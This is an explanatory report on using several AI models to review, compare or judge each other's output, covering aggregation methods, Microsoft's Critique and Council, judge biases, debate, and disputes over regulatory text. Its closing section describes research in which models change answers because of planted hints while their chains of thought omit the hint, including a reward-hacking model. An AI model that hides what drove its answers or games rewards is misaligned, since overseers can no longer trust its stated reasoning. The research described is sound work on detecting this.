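Suppose readers A and B agree on 86% of claims, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The left side of the second equation is then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, which is (2*a* − 1)². Reader A is therefore right 95% of the time. The same steps, which require no known answers, give 90% for B and 80% for C.

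The full method allows for readers who make one kind of mistake more often than another, such as accepting false claims more often than rejecting true ones. *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, Toloka's documentation for a software version of the method, describes a program that estimates the probability of each possible answer from the readers' responses and their current error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. The program repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize, and gives more weight to readers who seem reliable.

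This method fails when readers share mistakes, because agreeing on wrong answers raises their estimated accuracy. Suppose three readers are each right 90% of the time. A and B share 60 mistakes in 1,000 claims, as before, while C's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A and B now agree on 92% of claims, and each agrees with C on 82%. The calculation estimates A's and B's accuracy at 95.8% each and C's at 84.9%, so it underrates the only reader who could have caught the shared mistakes. Based on those estimates, an answer that A and B agree on would seem to have a 0.2% chance of being wrong, when the real figure is 6.5%.

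Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) show in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that combining judges' answers can fail even when each judge's true accuracy is known. In their example with three judges, a method that assumes independence is almost certain of the wrong answer because it counts repeated agreement as independent evidence. They propose a method that also estimates the dependence between judges, and it did better on three real datasets. Kohli found that two existing methods, the Dawid and Skene method and voting weighted by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine models and an independent panel, even with access to the correct answers.

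Hossain and colleagues used about 100 answers labelled by people to choose the best voting rule for each dataset. They chose a plain majority vote for all eight datasets of factual claims, so the more elaborate rules offered no advantage there.

People should read a sample of answers even when the models agree, because doing so would expose shared mistakes like those of A and B. The Dawid and Skene estimates imply that 100 claims on which A and B agree will probably contain no errors, but at the real error rate, six or seven would be wrong.

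## Microsoft's Critique and Council: one model reviews or compares others

Companies can now buy office software that uses one model to review or compare the output of others. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced two functions for Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports with citations. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another revises it before delivery. In Council, two models each write a full report and a third compares them. The announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, is a blog post by a Microsoft employee with the username gauravanand (2026).

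Microsoft's roadmap entry for Critique, *RM558538* (2026), listed it as still in development in late November 2026, with general release planned for December. The entry for Council, *RM553213* (2026), gave the same release month. Microsoft had originally planned to release both in July. Before general release, only members of Frontier, Microsoft's programme for trying experimental features, could use them, and a company's administrator first had to allow Anthropic's models.

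Microsoft announced Critique as the default. In April it edited its notice to administrators, *MC1265765* (2026), to say that Critique runs when the user selects it from a menu. However, a Microsoft help page, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, describes it as automatic. Users who rely on the second model should check that Critique is selected in the menu.

### One question, two routes

Suppose the treasurer from the loan example asks Researcher how much more her company can borrow under its agreement with the bank. The company's files contain both the agreement and an amendment to it. The right answer is nothing, because the company owes $64 million and the amended limit is $60 million. A model that finds only the original agreement will answer $6 million.

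If she selects Critique, GPT plans the search, chooses the sources and writes the draft. Claude then checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the question and whether each key claim has a precise citation, and produces an improved version. If GPT found both documents but overlooked the changed figure, Claude has a good chance of correcting it. If GPT never found the amendment, the $6 million figure may stay in the report, because it has a genuine citation to clause 21. In its announcement, Microsoft attributes Critique's better citations mainly to better use of the sources already found, not to finding more.

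If she selects Council, GPT and Claude search and write separately. Microsoft keeps both reports in full and adds a summary, called a cover letter, of where they agree, where they differ and what is unique to each. If only Claude found the amendment, the cover letter should show her that one report gives $6 million and the other nothing, and she then has to open the documents. If both models missed the amendment, the cover letter will list the $6 million as a point of agreement.

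| Decision | Critique | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources to use | GPT | GPT and Claude, separately |
| What the first version contains | GPT | GPT and Claude, one report each |
| Which differences matter | Claude | A judge model |
| Which version of a disputed fact is right | Claude, before delivery | The reader |

The announcement doesn't name Council's judge model.

### A gain of 13.8%

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. TechRadar's *Microsoft and OpenAI are making AI research tools smarter* reports that Critique scored 57.4 out of 100. The best system in the original DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.4. Critique's lead is 7.0 points, or about 13.8% of Perplexity's score. Microsoft gives a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true lead could be from about 3 to 11 points.

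OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the scoring. It was the strictest of the three judge models in the DRACO paper, and its lower scores make a given lead in points look larger as a percentage. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as judge, the same Perplexity system scored 70.5, so a seven-point lead would be 10%.

Microsoft ran the test itself, and for Perplexity it used the score published in February instead of testing the product again. TechRadar points out that Microsoft did not compare Critique with newer single models such as GPT-5.4. An independent test could well rank the products differently. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which does not cover Microsoft's tool, puts OpenAI's o3 Deep Research ahead of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research on coverage. DRACO puts Perplexity well ahead of o3, although the two tests used different versions of Perplexity's product.

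The lead over Perplexity also doesn't measure what the second model contributes, because Researcher and Perplexity differ in many other ways. The announcement measures that contribution by comparing Critique with Researcher using a single model. Critique added 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of ten fields. If these are points on DRACO's scale of 0 to 100 for each category, as seems likely, Claude's review raised the overall score by about three points, and more than half of the seven-point lead would have existed without it.

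Even those three points may not come from using a different model, since GPT might have improved its own report by reviewing it a second time. The announcement doesn't compare review by a different model with self-review, and it gives no score for Council.

### What DRACO counts

According to Harvard's author listing, Perplexity, an AI search company, built *DRACO* with Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School. To build it, Zhong and colleagues (2026) started with 1,000 difficult requests that people had sent to Perplexity's research tool in September and October 2025. They counted a request as difficult if the user seemed unhappy with the answer or gave it a thumbs-down. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and the team kept 100 of them, in fields such as finance, law, medicine and shopping.

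Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and other specialists then wrote marking schemes with a model's help. Each task has 39 criteria on average, and a judge model decides whether the report meets each one. The score is

*(points for criteria met − penalties) / highest possible points*

and cannot fall below zero. A report that earns 62 of 100 possible points and has one ten-point penalty scores 52%. Penalties are usually 10 to 25 points but reach 500 for dangerous medical advice.

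About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy. On average, 20.1 of these per task reward a fact that the report should state, and only 0.4 penalise an error. DRACO is therefore good at detecting omissions, which most checkers miss, but an invented figure that the specialists did not anticipate may go unpenalised. If the treasurer's question were a DRACO task, a report with every expected fact and an invented 30-day grace period could get full marks.

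So a score of 57.4 doesn't mean that 57.4% of the report's claims are true. TechRadar called Critique "more than twice as reliable" as OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research because its score was more than twice as high, but DRACO doesn't measure reliability in that sense. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) tests such tools by scoring only the substantive claims in their reports, on the grounds that judging a report's overall quality is subjective.

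Perplexity helped build the test, which could have favored its product because the tasks came from its own customers. But it may also have put the product at a disadvantage, because the specialists had to revise the marking scheme whenever Perplexity's tool scored over 90% on a task. They did this for about 45% of tasks. No other company's tool was used to decide which marking schemes to revise, so the test may have been slightly easier for Microsoft's.

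### What a judge model adds to a dispute

A judge model can compare two long reports in seconds and find conflicts that a tired reader would miss. But it adds no evidence unless it opens the sources. If it has only the two answers to the treasurer's question, it can detect that they conflict, but it can't detect an amendment that neither one mentions.

A judge's preference can also depend on things unrelated to which answer is right. The best-known measurements are old. Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), showed judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also padded answers by repeating their points in other words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version in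 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to confirm this.

The DRACO results allow a newer check on that last tendency, because three judges from different developers graded the same systems:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
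| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's o3 Deep Research | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the order of the systems as stable across judges, which is true of the top four. But o3 scores 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini judges and 9.3 below it when Claude does. Replacing Gemini with Claude as judge raised the scores of the three Claude-based systems in the table by 5 to 12 points, while Gemini's own product gained 2.4 and OpenAI's lost 2.7. This looks like a bias towards familiar text, but it could also mean that Gemini scores Claude's reports too low, and there are no human grades here to settle which. GPT-5.2 shows no similar bias towards OpenAI's system, which is somewhat reassuring about Microsoft's test, where GPT-5.2 graded reports that GPT had drafted.

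Evaluators usually control for order effects by asking the model twice, with the answers swapped, and accepting a verdict only if it stays the same. Grading each report alone against fixed criteria, as DRACO does, eliminates the problem. Length is harder to control, since a longer report has more chances to include an expected fact. But length doesn't guarantee a high DRACO score. For example, o3 produced nearly three times as much output as the leading Perplexity system and scored far lower.

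Hiding the models' names stops a judge from favouring a brand, but the judge may still prefer text that resembles its own. A judge from a third developer has less reason to prefer either style, although it may share the mistakes of the models that wrote the reports. If Council's judge is a GPT or Claude model, one of the reports it summarises comes from its own family. It doesn't pick a winner, so any preference would show up in which differences it mentions and how it words them.

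### When the models argue

A judge may decide more accurately if the models have to defend their answers. In a *debate*, each model argues for its answer and attacks the other's before the judge decides. In the treasurer's case, one model would quote clause 21 and the other would quote the line in the amendment that replaces it, so even a judge who had read neither document could decide correctly.

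Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read, and they could support their arguments with quotations that a program had verified. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without any help. These are large gains, but by design one of the two debaters was always defending the right answer. Debate would not expose an error that both models made, such as missing the amendment.

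Most of the evidence against debate comes from a different setup, in which several models discuss a question, revise their answers and then vote. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li tested the effects of discussion and voting separately on seven standard tests and found that voting alone accounted for most of the improvement. Under the assumptions of their mathematical model, discussion moves some answers towards the truth and others away from it, with no expected gain in accuracy.

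The two results are compatible. In Khan's experiment, the debaters supplied evidence that the judge lacked. When all the models have already read the same material, discussion gives them little except each other's opinions. A debate is therefore likely to be more useful to a company if the debaters must quote the source and the judge can check the quotations.

### Accepting fewer answers

Another way to use several judges is to accept an answer only if enough of them endorse it, and send the rest to a person. The rule's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and its *coverage* is the share of all answers that it accepts. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) published measurements of both in *Theoria* in July 2026, using 185 very hard exam questions with short answers.

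Theoria, their own system, rewrites a model's answer as a chain of steps. Each step has to rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question. Judge models check the steps one at a time, and if a step fails and the system cannot repair it, Theoria declines the answer. They compared it with two simpler methods, in which Claude Opus or Codex, an OpenAI model, read the whole answer and gave a confidence score. Each of the three methods endorsed 105 answers. The last row here is the model that answered the questions, with no checking:

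| Accept an answer if | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods endorse it | 67 | 65 | 2 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| At least two endorse it | 109 | 102 | 7 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| At least one endorses it | 140 | 125 | 15 | 89.3% | 75.7% |
| The model gives it | 185 | 155 | 30 | 83.8% | 100% |

Each stricter rule costs more per error avoided. Requiring one endorsement turns away 45 answers, about 15 of them wrong. Requiring three endorsements instead of two turns away another 42, of which only five are wrong. If a person checks each answer for $100, as in the loan example, finding each of those five errors costs $840. That is worth paying if an error would cost $20,000, but not if it would cost $500.

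The samples are small, so the statistical range is about 90% to 99% for the 97.0% figure and 87% to 97% for the 93.6% figure. The counts may also be slightly off, because the paper has two lists of the wrong answers that Theoria endorsed, one with eight problems and one with nine, and only six problems are on both.

On its own, Theoria was no more precise than the simpler methods at the same coverage (91.4%, against 92.4% and 93.3%), but it was better at finding hidden assumptions. In a separate test, Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 arguments and had GPT-5.5 look for it, either step by step or by judging the whole argument. The step-by-step check found 29 of the 32 hidden assumptions, while the whole-argument check found 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors. The treasurer's $6 million depends on the hidden assumption that nobody has changed clause 21 since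 signing, and a judge that has to ask what justifies each step is more likely to notice it.

### Nine disputed answers

Nine of the answers Theoria endorsed contradicted the exam's official answer. Saldivar and Slivinski submitted these nine disagreements to a panel of four AI judges, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each judge could vote for the endorsed answer, vote for the official answer or call the question ambiguous, and a verdict needed three votes. The panel voted once with the answers labelled only A and B, and once with their origins shown.

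| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for Theoria's answer | 16 | 15 |
| Votes for the official answer | 7 | 9 |
| Votes for "ambiguous" | 13 | 12 |
| Verdicts for Theoria | 3 | 3 |
| Verdicts for the official answer | 1 | 1 |
| No verdict | 5 | 5 |

Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that showing the names had a minimal effect. The vote totals support this, but some votes changed in ways the totals don't show. On one question, the panel reached no verdict with the names hidden and chose Theoria with them shown. On another, Theoria's votes fell from three to one. At least seven of the 36 votes changed. Asking the panel twice with the names hidden would have shown how many votes change anyway, but the paper reports no such test.

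The panel gave the same verdict both times in only three of the nine disputes, siding with Theoria in two and with the official answer in one. Saldivar and Slivinski classify the other six as ambiguous. They also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, which counts any defensible answer as correct. That figure is hard to reconcile with the dispute in which the panel sided with the official answer both times, unanimously when it saw the names.

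A company could still use such a panel to sort its disputes. If spot checks show that stable verdicts are reliable, the three stable ones would save a person some work. Someone who can read the source would still need to check the six unstable ones.

### One report or a visible conflict

Critique gives the reader a single finished report. If Claude has changed a figure, she cannot see that the two models differed on it, so she has to check the report as she would check one model's work, without knowing where to start. Council gives her more to read, but its list of differences shows her where to look first.

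In the test on prostate cancer trials, if a tool had delivered only the answers that Claude gave after seeing GPT-4 Turbo's, about 40 of the 391 would have been wrong, and nothing would have marked them as doubtful. If the tool had shown the conflicts instead, and a person had settled them all correctly, 21 errors would have remained. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but a merged answer would still hide where they disagreed.

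Seeing the conflict helps only if the reader resolves it. Someone who reads just the cover letter is relying on a third model's summary, which, like any summary, can leave out a disagreement. Someone who compares the two reports and keeps the more convincing one is probably somewhat biased toward length and polish, as a judge model is. To resolve the conflict, the treasurer has to check the agreement and the amendment, which takes her a few minutes once she knows that the debt limit is in dispute.

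A merged report is more convenient for background reading, where a wrong detail does little harm, and by Microsoft's figures it is slightly better than one model's work. Council is worth the extra reading when a figure decides whether the company is in breach of its loan. If the report goes to the board, somebody has to settle the conflicts first and record how they did it, because the directors will see only the version the treasurer sends them.

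## Two models read the same regulation differently

The treasurer can settle the dispute over her debt limit by checking two documents, because the amendment plainly replaces one figure with another. Many rules and contracts are less clear. When two models interpret a regulation differently, one may be wrong, or the wording may allow both answers, and somebody has to find out which.

### One set of answers, three rankings

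*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about documents from India's central bank and its securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Each question came with the passages needed to answer it. Some asked which rule applies or how large a dividend a small bank may pay. Others asked which version of a rule was in force on a given date, or whether two passages contradict each other.

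Pall first scored the answers with a program that compares their wording and numbers with a reference answer. Such a program rejects many correct answers, for example "50%" where the reference has "fifty per cent", and can accept a wrong answer that shares enough words with the reference. Pall therefore also had two language models judge the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 874 answers that the program had rejected and accepted 685 of them (78%). Because Gemini was also one of the twelve models in the test, Pall added phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model from a different family. Phi4-mini marked every answer except those about contradictions, which need only a yes or no.

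Both judges had the same instructions, to accept an answer if its final value or fact matched the reference, allowing for rounding within 1%. They received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the regulation. So their disagreements were about whether an answer matched the reference, and neither could check whether the reference was right.

The choice of scoring rule changed which model looked best. Four of the twelve show how much:

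| Model | Text matching | phi4-mini's verdict | Accepted by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (10th) | 96.6% (joint 8th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (11th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.6% (joint 8th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (joint 7th) | 98.0% (joint 1st) |

(These ranks skip places after a tie. Pall's do not, so some of them differ.)

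A company uses the rule in the last column when its staff recheck the answers a program rejects but not the ones it passes, so scores can only rise. DeepSeek-R1-Distill goes from last to joint first because phi4-mini accepted 93 of the 99 answers that text matching had rejected, which was probably too many. The two judges disagreed on 14 of those answers, ten of which phi4-mini had accepted. Pall read them and found that seven of the ten were wrong.

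phi4-mini also seems to have followed its instructions loosely. Pall ran it again with the 1% allowance removed, so that only exact figures should count. A judge that applies a stricter rule should accept fewer answers, or at most the same number. Instead, 11 of the 12 models scored higher under the stricter rule, and LLaMA-3.3-70B gained 23 answers. Pall treats this as sensitivity to the size of the allowance, but the allowance cannot explain a change in that direction. More likely, a small change in the wording of the instructions altered verdicts that had nothing to do with rounding.

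### 174 disputes between the judges

The judges gave the same verdict on 80% of the answers that both had marked. Pall read 174 answers on which they differed and decided each one:

| Type of question | Disputes | Sided with Gemini | Sided with phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 68 | 44 (65%) | 24 (35%) |
| Which rule applies | 59 | 30 (51%) | 29 (49%) |
| Dates and versions | 47 | 25 (53%) | 22 (47%) |
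| Total | 174 | 99 (57%) | 75 (43%) |

A fair coin would produce a total at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Gemini's lead comes almost entirely from the calculation questions. On the other questions it won 55 disputes and lost 51, so knowing which judge had accepted an answer was almost no help in telling whether the answer was right.

Two acquaintances of Pall then decided 62 of the disputes independently, without knowing which model had written an answer or how either judge had marked it. The majority of the three human verdicts matched Gemini's in 32 cases (51.6%) and phi4-mini's in 30 (48.4%). The 57% figure covers more disputes but depends on one reader, who also built the test. By either figure, a company that always followed the same judge would settle more than 40% of disputes wrongly.

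Results were more reliable when the scoring methods did not conflict. Pall also read 64 such answers and confirmed the result in 57 (89%).

The two acquaintances also gave different verdicts on 11 of the 62 disputes they judged, and on questions about dates and versions they agreed only 62.5% of the time. They had to choose between right and wrong, so the results cannot show how many questions had no clear answer.

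Unclear text did not cause all of the judges' mistakes. In one calculation, a model showed sound intermediate steps but arrived at 19,000 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), and Gemini accepted the result even though the reference answer was 33,000 crore. Pall checked 28 of Gemini's verdicts by hand and found three errors, all of this kind. A person can settle such a dispute in seconds by comparing the two final figures.

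### 29 November, 30 November or 1 December

A harder question to settle is when India's rules for research analysts, published on 1 September 2014, came into force. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's output was 29 November 2014, while the reference answer is 30 November. Pall attributes the difference to an arithmetic error by the model.

Under SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Research Analysts) Regulations, 2014* (2014), the rules come into force "on the ninetieth day from the date of their publication". That wording leaves open which day to count first:

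- If 1 September is day 1, then 30 September is day 30, 31 October is day 61 and 29 November is day 90.
- If 2 September is day 1, each of those falls a day later, and day 90 is 30 November.

Counting the day of publication therefore gives DeepSeek's date. Lawyers usually leave that day out when a period runs "from" a date, which favours the reference answer. But SEBI (2014) announced in a press release, three days before the change, that the rules would take effect on 1 December, a date that neither way of counting gives. The regulator may have chosen that Monday because 30 November was a Sunday.

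An analyst publishing on 30 November without registering would have needed a licence according to the model and the reference answer, but not according to the regulator. A judge model with only the reference answer could not have detected this and would have marked 1 December as wrong. Pall does not report whether the two judges disagreed on this question, but they had little reason to, since they were instructed to reject a wrong date.

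Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered yes when asked whether a rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers a trade made on 15 December 2026. That answer is wrong under any way of counting days.

### Texts that divide people too

If a text is unclear, people as well as models should disagree about it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this on material from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each study according to written rules, for example by marking whether a text was about gun control. The students did not discuss difficult cases. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

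The models disagreed most on the texts that had divided the students. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous and 25% on texts where they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were about 9% and 24%.

Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the labelling rules for one study, with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and the students and models labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Writing the new rules together probably helped the students agree, but most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, even though they had only the written rules. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from the original rules. A company whose models keep disagreeing about "material"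 changes to a contract may benefit more from defining the word than from buying a better model.

Some of the splits in the study may be errors rather than differences of interpretation. A provision with three amendments and a double negative can have one right answer that people and models both often miss, which would produce the same pattern of disagreement as an ambiguous provision would. Weak models also add their own errors, and two of the smallest models in the test did worse with the longer, clearer rules. Nakamura and colleagues advise against using models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, because those models' disagreements may reflect limited ability.

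In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) labelled ambiguity separately from error. They count a summary as ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, one faithful to the source and one not. In an example from the news, Angela Merkel makes a statement after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This can mean that Trump commented on climate change and that Brexit also happened, which the article supports, or that Trump commented on both, which the article does not support.

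Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries, with two experts making the final decisions, and 131 (17%) were found to be ambiguous. Leaving these out raised the balanced accuracy of a model used as a checker from 75.6% to 82.6%. Some of the model's apparent errors had come from sentences with two readings, but it still made many mistakes on the clear ones.

Koupaee and colleagues also tested whether lasting disagreement reveals ambiguity. They had four copies of Meta's Llama 3 debate each sentence, two starting from the position that it was faithful and two from the opposite position. They counted a sentence as ambiguous if no copy had changed its position after three rounds. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy rose to 71.4% when a model read the arguments with a list of types of ambiguity to look for. Asking one model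 the same question 41 times and looking for a nearly even split in its answers scored only 52.0%.

A score of 66% makes the method a weak detector of ambiguity. If it were equally accurate on ambiguous and clear sentences, only about 28% of the sentences it flagged would be ambiguous, because clear sentences are much more common. Different or newer models might do better than four copies of Llama 3. Persistent disagreement is still a reason to read the passage, though the reader is more likely to find a plain error than an ambiguity.

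To tell ambiguity from error, a reader can look for the words in the source that support each answer. If only one answer has support, the other is probably an error. The ninetieth-day clause is ambiguous because its wording supports two dates, but nothing in the 2027 rule supports applying that rule to a trade in 2026.

### Settling a dispute without an arbiter

A company that has no reference answer and no model it can trust to decide could handle a dispute like this:

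1. Confirm that both models had the same documents and the same question.
2. Reduce the dispute to one claim.
3. Read the source passage.
4. If the passage settles the claim, stop.
5. If it does not, decide whether the text is ambiguous, information is missing or the question calls for judgement.
6. Report both readings, take the cautious option, or have a named person decide and record why.

In the loan example, both models had the same documents and the same request, but the treasurer should still check that neither program cut a document short or failed to read a scanned page. The models disagree about whether the company's debt limit is now 3.5 times its yearly earnings. She reads clause 21, then searches the amendment for "clause 21" and finds the line that changes 3.5 to 3.0. This settles the question, so asking a third model would add nothing. She records the answer and the page, and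 deals with the company being over its limit.

Pall's study shows why it helps to confirm what text the models received. In 449 cases, software had cut off part of the reference answer or the model's answer before phi4-mini saw them. When phi4-mini was given the full text, it changed its verdict in 52 of those cases, or about one in nine.

Some evidence also supports reducing the dispute to one claim. A second person answered 44 of Pall's calculation questions, and the matching program flagged eight of the answers as different from the reference. All eight gave the same value or conclusion as the reference and differed only in things like currency symbols or the amount of working shown. Writing down the claim that each answer makes resolves disputes of this kind.

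Reading the source matters most, as the research analysts' rule shows. But the passage alone may not be enough, since SEBI gave the applicable date in a separate press release. The treasurer should likewise look for letters or waivers from the bank that change how a clause works.

Some disputes survive a careful reading. These three use changed versions of the loan example:

| Type of dispute | Example | What would settle it |
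|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | The amendment, dated 1 June, lowers the limit "on the thirtieth day from the date of this amendment". The bank tests the debt on 30 June. | Written confirmation of the date from the bank |
| Missing information | The limit depends on audited earnings, and the auditor has not finished. | The audited accounts |
| Judgement | The company must tell the bank about any "material" sale of property, and it has sold a warehouse. | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

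The company owes $64 million, and the date its debt limit falls from $70 million to $60 million is ambiguous. If 1 June counts as day 1, the lower limit applies on 30 June and the company is in breach. If the count starts on 2 June, the lower limit begins on 1 July and the company passes the June test. A report that gives only one of these results hides that the outcome depends on a one-day difference in the count.

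To be cautious, the company could assume the $60 million limit applies and repay $4 million before the test, or it could ask the bank first. But it may need the cash, and asking may alert the bank to a problem. The finance director should therefore make the decision, and the record can be short: "12 June. Clause may take effect on 30 June or 1 July. We will repay $4 million by 29 June because we have the cash and a breach would let the bank demand the whole loan." If the same question comes up with another lender, the next person can see what the company decided and whether the reason still applies.

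When models are used to count something across many documents, the result can be given as a range that covers both readings. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its 200 loan agreements allow early repayment without a fee. If 120 clearly do, 60 clearly do not and 20 are ambiguous, the answer is between 60% and 70%. Nakamura and colleagues propose such ranges for research data and give a method for estimating them when people can review only a sample of the texts. The method uses disagreement between models as a first guess at which texts are ambiguous, then corrects that guess using the sample.

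There is less evidence for the last two steps. The linguists who looked for ambiguity had instructions and a list of types, and they reached an agreement of about 0.73, so trained people can recognise ambiguity fairly consistently. They did not have to separate it from missing information or matters of judgement, and the texts were not contracts. Naming the person who decides and recording the reason seem sensible, but none of these studies measured whether doing so leads to better decisions.

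NatWest's adviser reviews and EY's plan also rely on people at this point, but both deal with the output of one system, so they don't specify what staff should do when two models' outputs conflict. Cochrane's rule that reviewers decide in advance how to resolve disagreements is more specific, although it is for human readers. Before running two models, a company could likewise name the person who will resolve conflicting outputs.

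### When the system withholds its verdict

Software can also leave a case undecided. *Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system for text that may need both correction and protection, such as a hiring recommendation that accurately describes a candidate's qualifications but includes assumptions about her age. One model generates arguments for removing or rewriting passages, and another generates arguments for keeping what the source supports. They exchange lists of claims for up to five rounds. Three models from other developers then vote on each claim.

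An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the verdict for contradictions. It compares the set of passages that the verdict would remove or rewrite with the set that it would keep:

*overlap = passages in both sets / passages in either set*

If a verdict would remove passages P and Q and keep Q and R, the overlap is one third, because one of the three passages is in both sets. If the overlap is above 0.85, the program withholds the verdict, logs the conflict and returns a cautious fallback answer. Nearly all the withheld verdicts would have removed and kept exactly the same passages.

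Subasi and Chudziak tested the system on questions that invite stereotypes about age or disability, and on factual questions with either invented or correct answers:

| Test | Cases debated | Verdicts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Age stereotypes | 76 | 19 (25.0%) |
| Disability stereotypes | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| Disability stereotypes, one round only | 36 | 16 (44.4%) |
| Factual questions, invented answers | 49 | 0 |
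| Factual questions, correct answers | 24 | 0 |

The fall from 44.4% to 16.7% suggests that repeated exchanges resolve many of the conflicts. The confidence intervals that Subasi and Chudziak report for the two rates overlap slightly (29.5–60.4% and 7.9–31.9%), although their paper states that they do not. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Fewer verdicts were withheld, and the share of stereotyped answers also fell, by 22 percentage points with repeated exchanges and by 8 points with a single round. The second result matters because fewer withheld verdicts would be no improvement if the models had only changed their answers to agree with each other, as models sometimes do after criticism.

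The zeros on factual questions are limited evidence. With no conflicts in 49 cases, the true rate could still be about 6%. The check also detects only verdicts that contradict themselves, so a verdict can pass and still be wrong or unhelpful. Of the 49 cases with invented answers, about 30 ended with the correct answer, and most of the others ended with a cautious non-answer. Of the 24 answers that were correct from the start, the system kept 11 unchanged and replaced 13 with vaguer ones, without withholding a verdict on any of them.

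## When a model's stated reasons are not what produced its answer

When the finance director decides to repay $4 million early, she can write down why. A language model will also give reasons if asked, and many models write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. These reasons may be good and still not be what produced the model's answer.

### Five loan offers

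Suppose the treasurer wants to replace the loan and asks a model to rank offers from five banks. In her request she mentions that the finance director has worked with Northgate Bank for years. The model ranks Northgate first, and the stated reason is that the bank's offer has the fewest restrictions on dividends.

That sentence about dividends is the model's stated reason. The computation that produced the ranking is separate and may have depended on the restrictions, the remark about the finance director or the order in which she pasted the offers. The evidence that the ranking is right is in the offers themselves, and Northgate's offer may be the best even if the model chose it because of the remark.

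A model's stated reason may not match the computation behind its answer because the model keeps no readable record of that computation. It produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and each step takes billions of arithmetic operations. If the treasurer asks why Northgate came first, the model generates new text that gives a plausible answer. Its training rewarded answers that were right or that people liked, and neither requires an accurate account of the arithmetic. A chain of thought written before the answer is better evidence, since the earlier words become input for the later ones and can affect the result. But factors that don't appear in the chain of thought can also affect the result.

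### Planting a hint

To catch a model leaving something out, researchers need to know what influenced it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic arranged this in 2025 by planting the influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeats their experiment with other models. It works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular option. In Young's version, that option is always wrong.
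3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its chain of thought argues for C from chemistry alone, it has left out the professor's opinion, which is what changed the answer. Researchers call this a lack of faithfulness, a term they also use for the separate problem of a summary that doesn't match its source.

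Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

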